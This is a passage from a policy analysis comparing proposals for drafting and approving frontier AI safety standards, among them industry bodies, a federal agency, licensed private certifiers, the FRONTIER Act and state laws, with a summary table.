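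The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The newsletter also suggests that the White House accord might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards. The accord may make the government less likely to sue, but it does not change the law, and private plaintiffs can still go to court.

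A 2004 law already gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition, and an organisation that notifies the authorities in advance faces ordinary damages instead of triple damages. The law protects only organisations with open and balanced procedures, so a private group of three developers would have trouble qualifying. It does not cover the companies that take part in setting the standards.

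An agreement between companies to slow down would restrict competition more than an agreement on how to test whether a model can break into a network, which leaves each company free to compete on everything else. Hassabis would let the body he proposes coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough, and Amodei wants developers to work together on the pace of development. It would be safer to leave that power to a public agency than to give it to a private standards body, because an agency can order a pause without the companies having to agree on one.

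### Smaller rivals and Meta

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules and said the dispute was over who writes them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, later called Amodei's proposals for a law "regulatory capture", because small companies cannot absorb the fixed cost of audits the way large ones can.

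Hassabis responds that models below the frontier would be exempt. That would spare their developers the cost of the tests, but it wouldn't resolve Gomez's complaint. Cohere sells to businesses, and if those businesses came to expect certification, an exempt company would lose sales because it lacked a certificate it had no part in designing. An exemption would also reduce safety, since people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

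Companies have used older standards bodies to shut out rivals in this way. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical pipe learned that a fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipe in its electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from competition law just because governments later adopted the code. That precedent gives companies such as Cohere a remedy if the founders of an AI body write a test to exclude them, but a lawsuit takes years, so a vote on the test would protect them better.

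Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's decision not to sign the European code is consistent with this view. The company did sign the White House accord, which leaves each company to develop its own controls.

李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the authority's first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. The authority would set that threshold, so Meta's competitors would decide when Meta's models should be tested, but Meta could refuse because the body is voluntary. A voluntary body has the least influence over the developers most opposed to outside rules, and if one of them released a dangerous model, restraint by the other three would achieve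 little.

Meta's argument has some merit while the science is so unsettled, because companies may learn more by trying different methods than by all using the same one. But if each company uses its own method, outsiders have no way to compare them. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them.

### Acceptance abroad

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. They also think the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start and protect funding for assessing effects on people's rights.

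Hassabis presents the American body as a first step towards shared international standards, but he does not offer other countries a seat on it. Stan reported that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, so other governments are unlikely to wait to be invited.

Foreign governments might use the tests without accepting the body. The European code of practice requires outside evaluation in many cases, and an evaluator certified by the new authority might meet that requirement if the AI Office agreed. That would save a developer from running the same test twice. But the AI Office would need to see the method and the raw results, which secrecy about security findings could prevent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.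 An ally with the right clearances could then check the details behind a public rating.

### A federal agency with the power to stop a release

Amodei prefers a public regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's idea of an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could block a model from its first day. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Unlike Hassabis's 30-day review, this rule would cover models that nobody outside the company ever sees.

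Such an agency could act against a developer that refused to cooperate, and its decisions would raise fewer constitutional problems than a private body's. It would still need a source for its tests. The FAA accepts DO-178C, a software standard that private committees of industry and government experts wrote, as one way for manufacturers to show that aircraft software is safe. An AI agency with the same legal power might well take its tests from the Standards Authority or the Frontier Model Forum, but it could refuse them, which would be its advantage over pure self-regulation.

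### Private certifiers that compete

Another group of proposals would leave the checking to several licensed private bodies. Dean Ball, who later helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, set out a version in April 2025 in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Each body would get its licence from a government office and publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose a body, follow its standards and submit to its audits in return for protection from some lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing their models. The government could revoke the licence of any body that ignored violations.

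The private body writes and applies the standard, and the government judges the body instead of the standard. A bad standard would affect only some developers, and a certifier could change its tests within weeks.

Competition could also weaken the standards. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a company avoids the most lenient certifier when its customers would not trust the approval. Under Ball's proposal, however, every licensed body's certificate gives the same protection in court, so a developer whose customers don't care which body certified it would choose the most lenient one. The licensing office would have to prevent this by setting a minimum standard, which means it would be writing part of the standard itself.

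California's SB 813 began in 2025 with a similar design. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or damage. Each organisation would have submitted a plan explaining its methods, and the attorney general's office, a legal body, would have judged whether that plan for testing AI was good enough.

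### What an auditor would apply under the FRONTIER Act

The idea reached Congress on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a general model in which the government sets standards for the outcome and licensed private organisations verify that a system meets them. Fathom has promoted this model for two years, so it is not a neutral judge. It reports that the government's testing centre would license the verifiers under the June draft.

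Obernolte's next bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, came in July (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that supports the bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

On that description, the developer writes the framework and the verifier decides whether it is adequate. This is a stricter check than asking whether the developer followed its own rules. Suppose a framework allows the release of a model that can take over a simulated company network in half its attempts. A verifier under the bill would have to judge whether 50% is too high, while an ordinary auditor would confirm that the developer had measured the rate correctly and kept to its limit.

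Under this proposal, whoever defines "acceptable" would in effect write the standard. That could be a federal agency or each verifier. If each verifier defines it, the result would be close to Ball's model, and two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework. They would have little settled science to rely on at present. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about the main risks.

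Trahan told Nolan (2026) that she wants the work done in a civilian agency, where AI governance "can be seen and questioned", instead of inside the national security system. Outsiders could then more easily challenge a bad definition of acceptable risk than under the June executive order, where the threshold is classified. Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI by early December.

### State laws and the developer's own text

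The states have moved faster by not deciding who would draft standards. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. California's SB 53 works in much the same way.

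Under both laws, the developer writes the framework. An auditor could check whether the developer did what it promised, but a developer with modest promises would pass easily. A company that promises more than its competitors also takes on more legal risk, because it can get into trouble for breaking promises the others never made. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less.

The frameworks are still useful because legislators can compare them, and a future drafting body could start from the strictest rule that at least one company already follows. A regulator also needs the power to access models and check whether they match the frameworks. The House of Commons business committee warned in November that British law does not provide this power.

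None of the proposals sets an end date for the drafting body, although Hassabis would retire old tests. The table shows how each arrangement would divide the work, with FINRA for comparison. Where a proposal doesn't name a funding source, the table gives the likely one, marked "probably".

| Arrangement | Drafter | Approver | Funder | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA's staff and board | The SEC | Member firms | None |
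| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Federal oversight, with no approval procedure yet | Mostly industry | None |
| Treasury-backed plan | A new regulator, with the AI and financial industries | Undecided; the regulator would report to the SEC | Undecided | None reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority that the three developers plan | No public body | Probably the founders | None reported |
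| Amodei's federal agency | The agency, perhaps using private standards | The agency | Congress would decide | Congress would decide |
| Ball's private certifiers | Each licensed body | A government office licenses the body, not the text | Probably developers' fees | When the licence ends |
| SB 813 as introduced | Each designated organisation | The attorney general, through the organisation's plan | Probably developers' fees | When the designation ends |
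| FRONTIER Act | The developer writes its framework | A licensed verifier | Probably developers, as the verifiers' customers | Congress can change the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody in advance | The developer | The legislature can change the law |
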